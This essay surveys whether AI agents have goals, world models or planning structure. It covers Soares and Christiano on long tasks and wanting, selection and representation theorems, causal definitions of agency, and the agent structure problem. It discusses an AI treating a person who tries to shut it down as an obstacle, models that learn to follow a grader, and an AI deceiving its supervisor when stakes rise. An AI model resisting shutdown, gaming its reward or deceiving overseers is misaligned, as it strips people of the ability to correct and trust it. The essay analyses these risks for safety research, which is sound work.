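Few training tasks offer explicit lotteries, but ordinary choices with different stakes can serve the same purpose. Suppose trying a door that sometimes sticks takes a robot one minute and, if the door opens, saves it a detour of d minutes. Trying the door is worthwhile if the probability that it opens is above 1/d. Detours of 1.25, 2 and 5 minutes set thresholds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so a robot that chooses well in all three cases must have a rough estimate of the probability. If every detour takes five minutes, the robot only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.2.

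Ordinary training is furthest from the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem. Developers often vary the lighting or friction in a robot's simulator, but they don't intervene on every variable that affects success. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer kinds of change to have learned a less complete causal model.

They also warn that reward can favour a causal model the agent can't learn, because the training data fit several models equally well. The robot that can't reach the light switch has this problem. If nobody interferes with the light during training, both explanations for the unlocked door fit everything the robot observes and lead to the same reward.

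## Whether robust success implies a goal

A system can know what results its actions will have without preferring any of them. Nate Soares thinks a system that can complete long, difficult tasks will almost always act as if it prefers some results to others.

### Obstacles and targets

Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in 2023, when some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much. They asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the same models were also bad at long projects, such as novel engineering work, and that these were more or less the same fact. The argument has roughly four steps:

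1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off towards a new target at each obstacle won't reliably reach the one it started with.
3. A system that does reach it reliably must therefore keep turning back towards it, whatever gets in the way.
4. Turning back towards a target in this way is what wanting means in the behavioural sense.

Soares admits that the connection between robust success and having a goal seems almost tautological. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays is steering the board towards checkmate from many positions. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might start to say that one did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

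Persistence matters more in longer tasks. Suppose a project meets 20 unexpected obstacles. A system that returns to its target after each one with probability 0.9 finishes about 12% of such projects, while one that returns with probability 0.99 finishes about 82%. Training that rewards finished projects would strongly favour the more persistent system. But the persistence only has to last as long as the project, so the four steps don't imply that the system will still pursue the target after somebody cancels the task.

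Soares also claims that the target need not be the one the system was trained on, though by his own account he gives even less argument for this. Like Turner, he points out that evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who use contraception. He expects an AI's targets to be a messy mix of things that correlated with success in training. If so, the system may not treat cancellation as the end of its task, and would then treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

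### A system that answers questions about any outcome

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most of X without wanting X. If asked about Y instead, it may work just as well towards Y. Language-model agents already find ways around obstacles when prompted to achieve something, and a different prompt gives them a different target. Arguments about AI risk depend on a kind of wanting that people can't easily redirect or test for. Christiano thought that Soares had defined wanting so broadly that it included prompted agents, and then drawn conclusions that follow only for this narrower kind.

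Christiano does expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but his reason is that a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. He sees no special role for task length. The o3 checkpoints described earlier fit his explanation better, since their tendency to follow the grader grew during a training run and appeared mostly in short programming tasks.

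Defenders of Soares answered with one of his earlier arguments, that the world is too complicated for anyone to ask for a complete plan in advance. If a chess opponent has about 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan that covers ten of those turns needs about 590 trillion branches. A question-answering system must therefore either recommend running another reasoner during the game or take part in every move. People then have to make the other reasoner safe or follow a series of moves they don't understand, in which case calling the system an oracle makes them feel safer without reducing the danger.

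Another reader replied that consulting the system at every step needn't make it want the final result. If a project takes six months and a person grades each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help, the AI might learn to aim for a good grade each hour, and the project could still succeed. Companies work somewhat like this, since an employee can please a manager without caring about the five-year plan. A defender said the employee still wants something. The reader agreed, but thought that how far ahead a system's goals extend matters a great deal for safety.

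*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a training design that helps locate the disagreement. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is to predict accurately and the actor's is to follow the critic, but together they steer towards reward. Similarly, Christiano's question-answerer and a program that carries out its answers could together pursue X for months.

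Whether people can stop them depends on where X is stored. If it is in a prompt, a person can read it and change it. The two sides nearly agreed on this. A defender of Soares accepted that prompted agents would be fairly safe if their aims stayed readable and changeable, but still counted them as wanting things. The reader who had described the hourly grades accepted that heavy use of reinforcement learning could remove that safety. Developers now train agents with heavy reinforcement learning, so agents that took their targets from prompts in 2023 are weak evidence about current ones.

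Soares's argument is therefore good evidence that a successful agent will persist while it has a task. But Christiano is right that the argument doesn't show the agent will keep pursuing the target after the instruction ends.

### How persistent wanting could stay safe

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reviewed *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* and found its main point correct but familiar. People who are relieved that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals by itself, and investors who are disappointed that it can't found and run a company, are describing the same fact. Byrnes listed three reasons why such wanting need not end in disaster:

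- An AI can want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, as people do. If the second want is strong enough, it wins when they conflict.
- Developers might build the wanting so that it doesn't carry over to new situations in a way that makes turning on them attractive. Byrnes doubts that supervising an AI's process step by step would achieve this in practice, but thinks the idea is sound in principle.
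- People can decide not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals autonomously, and keep a person in the loop, despite the economic pressure to do otherwise.

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 10 to finishing a project and -50 to deceiving its supervisor. It will report a failure honestly. If it later takes on a project that it values at 100, the same aversion to deception is too weak to keep it honest. For the AI to remain honest, its integrity has to outweigh anything it might gain by abandoning that integrity.

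None of the three denies that long tasks require persistence. The first two depend on developers having some control over what the AI comes to want, which Soares thinks they will lack. His evidence is mainly the comparison with evolution. That comparison is loose because developers can test a system and retrain it when they dislike the result.

### Goals that arrive as input

The world-model theorems can't settle this dispute, because their agents receive each goal as input. In the example of the sticking door, a robot had to do well whether its goal was at most seven successful pushes or more than seven. To do equally well at both, the robot must know how often the door opens, but its success doesn't show that it prefers either open or shut doors.

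Those theorems don't imply that a system has a standing preference, and their premise excludes some standing preferences. For example, a robot that refused ever to leave a door shut would have a failure rate of 1 on every goal that required a shut door. But a preference could still show itself when the robot has no instructions, when two routes are equally good, or on goals longer than the theorems cover.

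Richens and Everitt study agents that pursue a single utility function through many changes, which sounds more like having a goal of one's own. But their procedure starts with the utility function and uses it to work out what the agent believes. Without it, different beliefs could explain the same behavior. For example, the robot that waited for a courier switched doors when the chance of an open street was about 0.71. If it values deliveries at both doors equally, it must believe that the courier comes to the front 70% of the time when the street is open. But a robot that puts the figure at 90% and values a delivery at the back 1.8 times as much as one at the front would switch at the same point.

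How goal-directed a system appears can depend on what the observer counts as an outcome. Suppose a person tells a robot to go left or right, each half the time, and it always obeys. The robot scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness if the possible goals concern only its position, because the best prediction is then an even chance of left and right. If the goals can also depend on the instruction, "be where the instruction says" predicts every move, and the robot gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction when applying the measure to such agents.

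The obedient robot might then have one permanent goal, a match between its position and its instruction. An experimenter could test this by writing the instruction on a whiteboard that the robot can reach. If the robot's goal is the match itself, it may wipe the board and write down its current position. If its goal is to do what the person asked, it will drive to the place written on the board.

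*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a more realistic test, in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B was told to reach a goal square in a text grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another grid, the key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model picked it up 67% of the time.

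Something other than the instruction drew the model towards the key. It could be a weak preference for having keys or a habit learned from puzzles in which keys usually matter. Devaluing the key, as Adams and Dickinson devalued sugar pellets for their rats, would help to distinguish the two. For instance, the researchers could tell the model that picking up the key ends the run and see whether it still moves towards the key.

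### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Its classical form looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal. There are always many such rewards, including a constant reward, which makes any behaviour optimal.

Observing several environments removes some of the candidates. Suppose a cleaning robot in a straight corridor always drives east with its rubbish. It might be heading for the chute, the east end or the brighter end, or it might be indifferent and always choose east out of habit. Observers then move the chute and the lamp:

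| Chute | Brighter end | Robot drives | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | East | East | Chute, east end, brighter end, indifference |
| West | West | West | Chute, brighter end, indifference |
| East | West | East | Chute, indifference |

The observers can also learn how much the robot values reaching the chute compared with its battery charge. If it makes a detour of 40 metres to reach the chute but not one of 50, it values a delivery as much as the charge it uses to drive somewhere between 40 and 50 metres. They can learn only this ratio, because rescaling the robot's utilities wouldn't change its choices.

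Testing the robot in more environments can't by itself rule out indifference, because an indifferent robot may do anything. The observers also need an assumption about how the robot chooses between equally good policies. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason. Under that assumption, a robot that turns round when the chute moves can't be indifferent.

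According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can design environments and watch an agent in them can in principle identify its goal. The result requires the agent to see everything relevant, maximize utility perfectly and carry its goal over to every new environment without error. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. The last condition is a particular problem for safety, because it assumes that the goal carries over, which is often what the observer wants to find out.

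### One destination from every start

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) makes precise the idea that reaching one outcome from many starting points is evidence of a goal. Suppose a robot starts at one of three docks and makes a single move, which can end at any of the three, and its utility depends only on where it ends up. A policy assigns a final dock to each starting dock, so there are 3³ = 27 policies.

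| Final docks across the three starts | Policies | Values that make the policy optimal |
|---|---|---|
| The same dock every time | 3 | That dock is at least as good as the others |
| Two different docks | 18 | Those two are equal, and the third is no better |
| Three different docks | 6 | All three are equal |

Wentworth and Lorell's main example, a system that always stays where it is, belongs in the last row. In this setting, the theorem implies that the six policies in that row are exactly the ones that fit only equal values.

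For longer journeys, the proof works backwards. It assigns each earlier position the value of the best final dock still reachable from it, then checks for pairs of positions between which the policy chooses inconsistently. Each such pair implies that two final docks have equal value, and together these equalities can extend to every dock. If the policy is slightly worse than optimal, the values only need to be nearly equal.

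With ten docks, a robot has ten billion possible policies for a single move. Only ten of them lead to the same dock from every start, so a randomly chosen policy would almost never do this. But a ball in a bowl also ends up at the bottom from every start, and people don't usually say it has a goal. A wall in the bowl would stop the ball, so it doesn't meet Soares's definition, which also requires getting past obstacles.

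Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof fails when information is hidden. A robot that ends up at three different docks might like them equally, or it might prefer one and be mistaken about how to get there.

### The same goal with different beliefs

Mistaken or incomplete beliefs are a problem even when the observer already knows the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows that treatment 1 helps 60% of its current patients and treatment 0 helps 40%. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

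Two causal models agree completely about the original patients but disagree about the new ones:

| | Treatment 1 helps | Treatment 0 helps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 20% | Treatment 1 |
| Second model | 40% | 80% | Treatment 0 |

Nothing the AI has done so far shows which model it has. The data only imply that it believes treatment 1 will be between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better. An observer who saw it switch to treatment 0 might think its goal had changed, even though it was applying the same goal to a model the observer hadn't considered.

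Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a choice in advance, which is easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. Suppose 90% of the original patients had that blood pressure. Among all patients given treatment 1, 80% had it and recovered. Among all those given treatment 0, 50% had it and did not recover. The AI must then believe that the new patients' recovery rate is at least 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3 higher with treatment 1, so it won't choose treatment 0. An observer can learn more about what a goal will lead to in real use from tests that closely resemble that use.

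The problem gets worse when agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for cheese, one of which walks away. That mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

### Whether the system would have adapted

Kenton and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by defining an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider.

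The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25% of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left. A mouse that wants cheese should turn left if experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, as long as it can learn about the change. It should also turn left if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

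Further interventions distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenters make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse goes. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Watching the mouse in its usual maze might not reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A robot that aims to have a building clean next week can therefore look just as directed at the building's state tomorrow.

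The causal test has its own weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every intervention, which real systems don't. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the experimenters leave out the cheese, they will conclude that the mouse values its position. MacDermott and colleagues add that somebody must label some variables as the rules by which others behave, and that without those labels the method finds no agent in the mouse example. They prefer a graded score to a yes-or-no answer, but concede that their score may not hold outside the situations in which they measured it.

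Other graded measures ask different questions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy is close to the best one for many sparse rewards, which are zero in most situations. Their measure is easier to compute. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They define its score as

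(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

For example, a model has to measure some blocks with an unreliable ruler, then build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and making full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17. If the model's towers average 16.5 centimetres, it scores 0.75. Separate tests of each part of the task provide the estimate of the model's skill, so a model with little skill can still score 1 if it uses all the skill it has.

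Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of a perfect score, often because they took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the method can still distinguish lack of effort from lack of skill. A perfect score would show the persistence that Soares describes, but the goal would still come from the prompt, so Christiano's objection would apply unchanged.

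### Counting the training process as part of the agent

Training by reward seems to satisfy the causal definition automatically, because the trained policy would have been different if its actions had produced different effects. In the earlier example with two actions, a reward for going left made left more likely. If right had earned the reward, the same update would have made right more likely.

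Kenton and colleagues accept this for the training process and the policy together, but not in general for the policy alone. They compare the policy to a thermostat, which fails a test like Levine's because it can't adapt to a heater that cools the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Most trained policies are likewise fixed after training unless somebody retrains them.

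Including the training process makes the definition very easy to meet. The table robot passes because, if the chute had been at the west end, training would have given it a table that sent it west. Yet it still drives into the locked door. In this wider system the training adapts to reward, so meeting the definition shows little more than that training tends to increase reward. It doesn't show that the robot will look for another route after training has stopped.

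Some policies adapt while their parameters stay fixed. Gwern's recurrent network, for example, changed levers after the rewards swapped. A coding agent also responds to an unexpected effect of its action when it reads an error message and tries a different command. By changing one thing at a time after training, experimenters can investigate which changes such a system can detect and what outcome its adjustments preserve.

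A system may robustly pursue an outcome other than the one training rewarded. Suppose developers tell a deployed planning robot that only rubbish in the sorting room now counts. If the robot understands this and still finds new routes to the chute whenever they lock a door, it is an agent by the causal definition, without relying on its training process. It would also be the kind of system Soares expects, one that persistently pursues something that was only correlated with reward.

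## Whether the same behaviour implies the same internal structure

Two programs can both output 5,050 as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, although one adds them one by one and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. The answer alone doesn't show which method a program used. Similarly, suppose observers fix the outcomes in advance, exclude constant utilities and test a robot in many buildings, and it always acts as a maximizer of clean floors would. They know which action the robot takes in each situation but not how it arrives at that action, so they can't tell whether anything inside it represents a clean floor.

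### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagines a machine whose programmers have stored in it every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the reply it contains. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with everything typed so far, and so on. If the programmers have done their job, the machine replies sensibly to anything. Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers thought of anything clever it says, such as a pun.

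Block claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour doesn't count as intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows its lack of intelligence. The machine does differ from a person in one behaviour, since its tape runs out after an hour. Block answers that the programmers could write a longer tape for a longer test, and that people can't talk for ever either.

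The example also applies to goals. Suppose the tape contains only the conversations of somebody determined to sell a car. Whatever the other person says, the machine brings the conversation back to the car, so in Soares's behavioural sense it wants to sell one. But the machine contains only sentences in a certain order, with no representation of a sale that it compares with other outcomes.

### What a representation theorem assigns

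Philosophers use the term "representation theorems" for results such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's. Some have taken the utilities and probabilities that these theorems construct to be the agent's actual desires and beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems give no reason to equate them. Similar behaviour can come from different internal structures, as when a bank teller and a cash machine both dispense money.

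In one thought experiment, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, and so his actions, stay the same. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes that a certain plan would do so, but he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem works only from his preferences, so it still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

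Such a mind would be impossible if beliefs and desires were by definition whatever fits a person's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this definition is an assumption about psychology that the theorem doesn't supply, and that it is doubtful even for people. For example, someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a related problem in 2000, which is that the same preferences also fit other calculations. Suppose a robot gives a courier a 70% chance of coming to the front door and a 30% chance of coming to the back, and gets utility 1 for waiting at the right one. The expected utilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Now replace each probability p with 9p + 1, which gives 7.3 and 3.7. These numbers aren't probabilities, since they add up to 11 while a certainty scores only 10. For each door, multiply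 the numbers by the utilities, add the results, and subtract the sum of the utilities:

- front: 7.3 × 1 + 3.7 × 0 − 1 = 6.3
- back: 7.3 × 0 + 3.7 × 1 − 1 = 2.7

Both totals are nine times the expected utility, whatever the utilities are, so the two calculations always rank the options in the same order. *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks when such alternatives describe different psychologies and when they differ only in notation. Here the difference seems to be only notation, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, because each number on one scale corresponds to exactly one on the other. The injured Holmes is a harder case, because no change of scale turns Moriarty's desires into Holmes's old ones.

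### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by attributing them to it. He thought it was a mistake to demand anything more behind the behaviour. Belrose and Pope's goal reductionism is closely related to this view.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots to argue that such a pattern doesn't depend on an observer. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with nine dots wrong, one can instead send a short description of the bars and a list of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each. The bars are a real pattern because they make a shorter description possible, whether or not anybody has noticed them. If noise has made every dot as likely to be black as white, describing the bars saves nothing.

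Referring to beliefs and desires shortens the description of people in the same way. A passage from Dennett in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* compares an Earthling, who predicts people from what they want and believe, with a Martian, who charts their physical movements. These movements follow so many complicated paths that anyone without the concepts of belief and desire would be unable to explain why the Earthling's predictions succeed.

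Dennett is right that the pattern is a fact about the behaviour, but a pattern in 900 dots doesn't guarantee that the next 900 will continue it. As long as every door in the office building stays open, "it takes rubbish to the chute" is a short and accurate description of the table robot, the value robot and the planning robot. When somebody locks a door in the corridor, the description stays accurate only for the planning robot.

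A defender of Dennett can say that the pattern of behaviour should include what a system would do in every possible situation. Dennett and Block then disagree only about systems that would act alike in all of them, and two such systems are equally safe. In practice, though, developers see only a few of those situations.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Conant and Ashby called any fixed rule from events to responses a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every successful regulator in a deterministic setting, even one that sees only part of its surroundings. The models in this theorem consist of beliefs, but an outside observer attributes those beliefs to the regulator.

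Take a thermostat with two internal states, heating and idle. At each step the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree if it is idle. The thermostat then reads the temperature. It switches to heating at 19 degrees and to idle at 21, and at 20 it stays in the state it was in. If it starts in the heating state at 19 degrees, it goes round this cycle for ever:

| State | Room now | Room after the step | Next state |
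|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 19 | 20 | Heating |
| Heating | 20 | 21 | Idle |
| Idle | 21 | 20 | Idle |
| Idle | 20 | 19 | Heating |

The heating state occurs only when the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, so an observer can interpret it as the belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. The idle state can be interpreted as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and heats it for one step expects 20 or 21, and then learns the exact temperature from the reading. The thermostat's next belief is consistent with the reading but vaguer. It is "20 or 21" if the reading is 21, and "19 or 20" if the reading is 20. The definition allows this because a reasoner may forget information.

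The theorem states that a system keeps things within acceptable limits if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update in this way and always imply that its goal is being met. The observer chooses the boundary between the system and its surroundings, the goal, and the set of combinations from which to read the beliefs. Different choices produce different beliefs for the same thermostat.

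Even a doorstop can be assigned a belief, namely that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. This belief never changes, because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and don't recommend taking it seriously. They contrast it with a detective who searches for clues and rules out suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would change with every discovery. Most interesting systems lie between these two, and Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure where.

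The observer had to know how the room warms and cools before listing the thermostat's beliefs. Under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an observer who knows nothing about an environment's transition probabilities can work them out from the agent's choices. The regulator theorem therefore applies to far more systems but gives much less information about each one.

### Encoded, stored and used

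People who say that an agent contains a world model may mean any of these:

- **Encoded.** Somebody outside the system could calculate the model from its choices.
- **Stored.** Some state inside the system carries the information in a form that a simple procedure can read.
- **Used.** The system's actions depend on that state in the way the model implies.

Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, meaning that the model can be calculated from the policy. Their algorithm does this calculation by offering the agent many bets and comparing its answers. Similarly, anybody can work out the factors 17 and 23 from the number 391 by division, although neither appears in its digits.

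Suppose a robot can either try a sticking door, which opens 70% of the time, or take a detour. Trying the door is worthwhile when its chance of opening is above 50%. A robot with a long table of correct choices for detours of every length encodes the 70%. Another robot may have an internal signal that tracks the figure but affects only its evening reports, so it stores the figure without using it to choose a route. If researchers change a robot's signal from 70% to 20% and it immediately takes the detour, that robot was using the figure.

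Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their algorithm derives a world model from a policy and its goals. All three relationships can hold for a system that has never carried out any of these calculations itself.

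| Result | What it establishes about the system |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern; Savage | Its choices fit a utility function, and in Savage's case probabilities, which need not match the real environment |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer who knows the environment can attribute beliefs to it |
| Richens and colleagues; Richens and Everitt | Its choices encode an approximate model |
| Nayebi; Yamin and colleagues (first theorem) | Its memory differs between situations that call for different actions |

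The memory theorems come closest to identifying the internal mechanism, because a robot that acts correctly in both of the identical-looking lobbies must rely on a difference in its memory. But that difference may be a single bit, which is much less than a model that predicts what each action will do. None of these theorems shows that a system compares predicted outcomes before it acts.

### The argument from size

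Block's argument only requires his machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. It can therefore survive the objection that nobody could build the machine, and he discusses the numbers behind that objection himself. There are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The logical possibility of such a machine doesn't help somebody who wants to know what is inside an AI system that exists.

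Even a short task can have too many possible histories for a network to store a separate response to each. A policy that acts for 30 steps and receives one of ten observations at each step can meet about 10^30 different histories. Even if each parameter in a trillion-parameter network could hold a complete table entry, the table would cover only one history in 10^18. A network that responds well to most of these histories must therefore compress, using the same parts for many histories. This assumes that the right response depends on the whole history. If only the latest observation matters, a table with ten entries is enough.

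Nobody can check 10^30 histories, so it matters how many correct answers are enough to rule out a lookup table. Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates this for a question-answering program of known length. Suppose a table contains N distinct entries, counting questions and answers separately. Under any encoding, the table takes up at least N log₂ N bits. For 502 different questions with 502 different answers, N is 1,004 and the minimum is about 10,011 bits. A 10,000-bit program that has answered all of them correctly is therefore not a lookup table. For a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters, the same formula requires about 207 billion correct answers. It requires more if many questions share an answer, because the table can then be shorter.

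Harwood calls this a very weak selection theorem. It uses a limit on a program's size and a record of success to draw a conclusion about structure, but only that the program isn't a table. The program may still compute a different function that happens to give the right answers on the tested questions. A reader added that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup. For example, a program that squares the last digit of any whole number might calculate the last digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts that as computing the function, since it works for every whole number without listing them all.

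### Why compression need not produce a planner

A short rule can work in a huge number of situations without searching over outcomes. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) gives the example of mazes without loops, where anyone who keeps to the left wall always reaches the end. A ten-by-ten grid has about 6 × 10^42 such mazes that connect every square, and this rule solves them all without containing a map or predicting where a turn will lead.

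A standard that required short routes would exclude the wall-follower, which may travel along nearly all of the grid's 99 connections between squares twice. A robot that knew the maze would go straight to the exit. But planning a route can take a lot of computing. A planner that considers four directions at each of ten steps has 1,048,576 routes to examine, unless it finds a way to skip most of them. A robot with a stored value for each square chooses faster, because it only compares the squares next to it. The planner's program may be shorter, though, so the structure that training favours may depend on whether memory or computing time is scarcer.

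Block makes a similar point about intelligence. The behavioural definition could be amended to require that a system respond sensibly without resources that grow exponentially. Block replies that this concedes his main claim, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. The condition also doesn't pick out the right processes. A computer that calculated the motion of every particle in a philosopher's body would meet it, because it would reuse the same equations instead of storing an exponentially growing table of responses. It would type what the philosopher would have typed, but Block thinks it wouldn't be doing philosophy. Many people would disagree, since the computer reproduces everything that happens in the philosopher's brain. Even so, nobody would infer from the typing alone that it was calculating the motion of particles.

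Whether a stronger filter would leave only planners is known as the agent structure problem. Wentworth posed a version of it in 2022, and Altair led a small team that tried to make it precise. They provisionally describe an agent as a policy with a world model, a part that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that selects among those results. The procedure has four steps:

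1. Run every policy in a class in every environment in a varied collection.
2. Discard the policies whose overall performance falls short of the ideal by more than a set amount.
3. Discard those whose description is longer than a set limit, which removes the tables.
4. Lengthen the runs, raise the required performance and lower the size limit, though never below the size of the shortest real agent, and see what remains.

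Altair hopes for a formula that gives the least amount of agent structure a network must have, based on its size, the length of its run and its performance. That minimum might be zero. In 2024 the team had neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because they hadn't defined "amount of agent structure". Altair thought a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof. *Agent structure problem*, a short encyclopedia-style entry, also calls the idea a pre-formal conjecture.

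Possible counterexamples are hard to judge. In the discussion of Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), a reader pointed out that a virus released into a large population can steer everybody towards coughing without choosing actions for their consequences. The reader also suggested a possible answer, that something that does choose actions this way might have had to build the virus. But natural selection produces viruses without planning, so that answer would cover engineered viruses at most.

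The later theorems cover only the world model, the first of the three parts in Altair's description. *Selection Theorems* noted a similar limit in the argument about committees of subagents, which concerns the form of an agent's goals and reveals very little about its internal architecture.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Some tests of behaviour reveal more about mechanism than others. Outcome devaluation separates habits from actions that depend on an outcome's current value. Adams and Dickinson used it when they put rats off sugar pellets, then gave them back the lever that had delivered them. The action must produce no outcome during the test. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a few unpleasant ones would have weakened even a pure habit through ordinary learning.

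Suppose experimenters carry each cleaning robot to the chute and let it drop rubbish there until it has learned that doing so no longer brings any reward. They then put it back at the far end of the corridor with a full bag. They record only its journey, because at the chute the robot could learn from the result.

The table robot drives east because its entries for the corridor haven't changed. The value robot has lowered its value for the chute from 1 to 0, but the squares on the way still have their old values of 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90. These lead it most of the way to the chute. When it reaches the 0.90 square, the best neighbour is the 0.81 square behind it, so it moves back and forth between the two without entering the chute.

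The planning robot's behaviour depends on how its target is set. If it keeps a value for each outcome and revises these values from experience, it doesn't set off once delivering the bag has lost its value. If its target is a fixed description, "rubbish in the chute", it delivers the bag as before, and an observer might think it is acting from habit. The locked door shows that it is planning, because it looks for another route, while a habit-driven robot keeps trying the usual one. Russek and colleagues' intermediate design, which keeps its rewards separate from its stored connections between places, stops delivering the bag when the outcome loses its value but doesn't immediately change its route when the door is locked.

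| Robot | The chute loses its value | The corridor door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| Table robot | Drives to the chute | Gets stuck |
| Value robot | Drives almost to the chute | Gets stuck |
| Stored connections, separate rewards | Doesn't go | Gets stuck |
| Planner with a fixed target | Drives to the chute | Takes the other route |
| Planner that revises its values | Doesn't go | Takes the other route |

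Failing the devaluation test is therefore not reassuring by itself, since the planner that persists with an unwanted target fails it too.

Both tests still measure only behaviour, so a lookup table could pass them if it had entries for devalued chutes and locked doors. But a complete table would again have to be very large. Twenty possible destinations, each worth visiting or not, and twenty doors, each open or locked, make 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If a system trained on a few thousand of these handles others drawn at random, it must have some general way of combining what each place is worth with how to get there, rather than a stored answer for each combination. That method may still be a shortcut that fails for some combinations.

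### Cases that nobody has tested

A reader of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* asked why anyone should care how a program works if its answers are right. Harwood replied that any finite table has no entry for some questions, so a difference in structure leads to a difference in behaviour somewhere. The reader thought the choice of algorithm mattered much more than whether the program is a table. The same is true of the robots, because we can know that a robot isn't a table without knowing whether it can plan.

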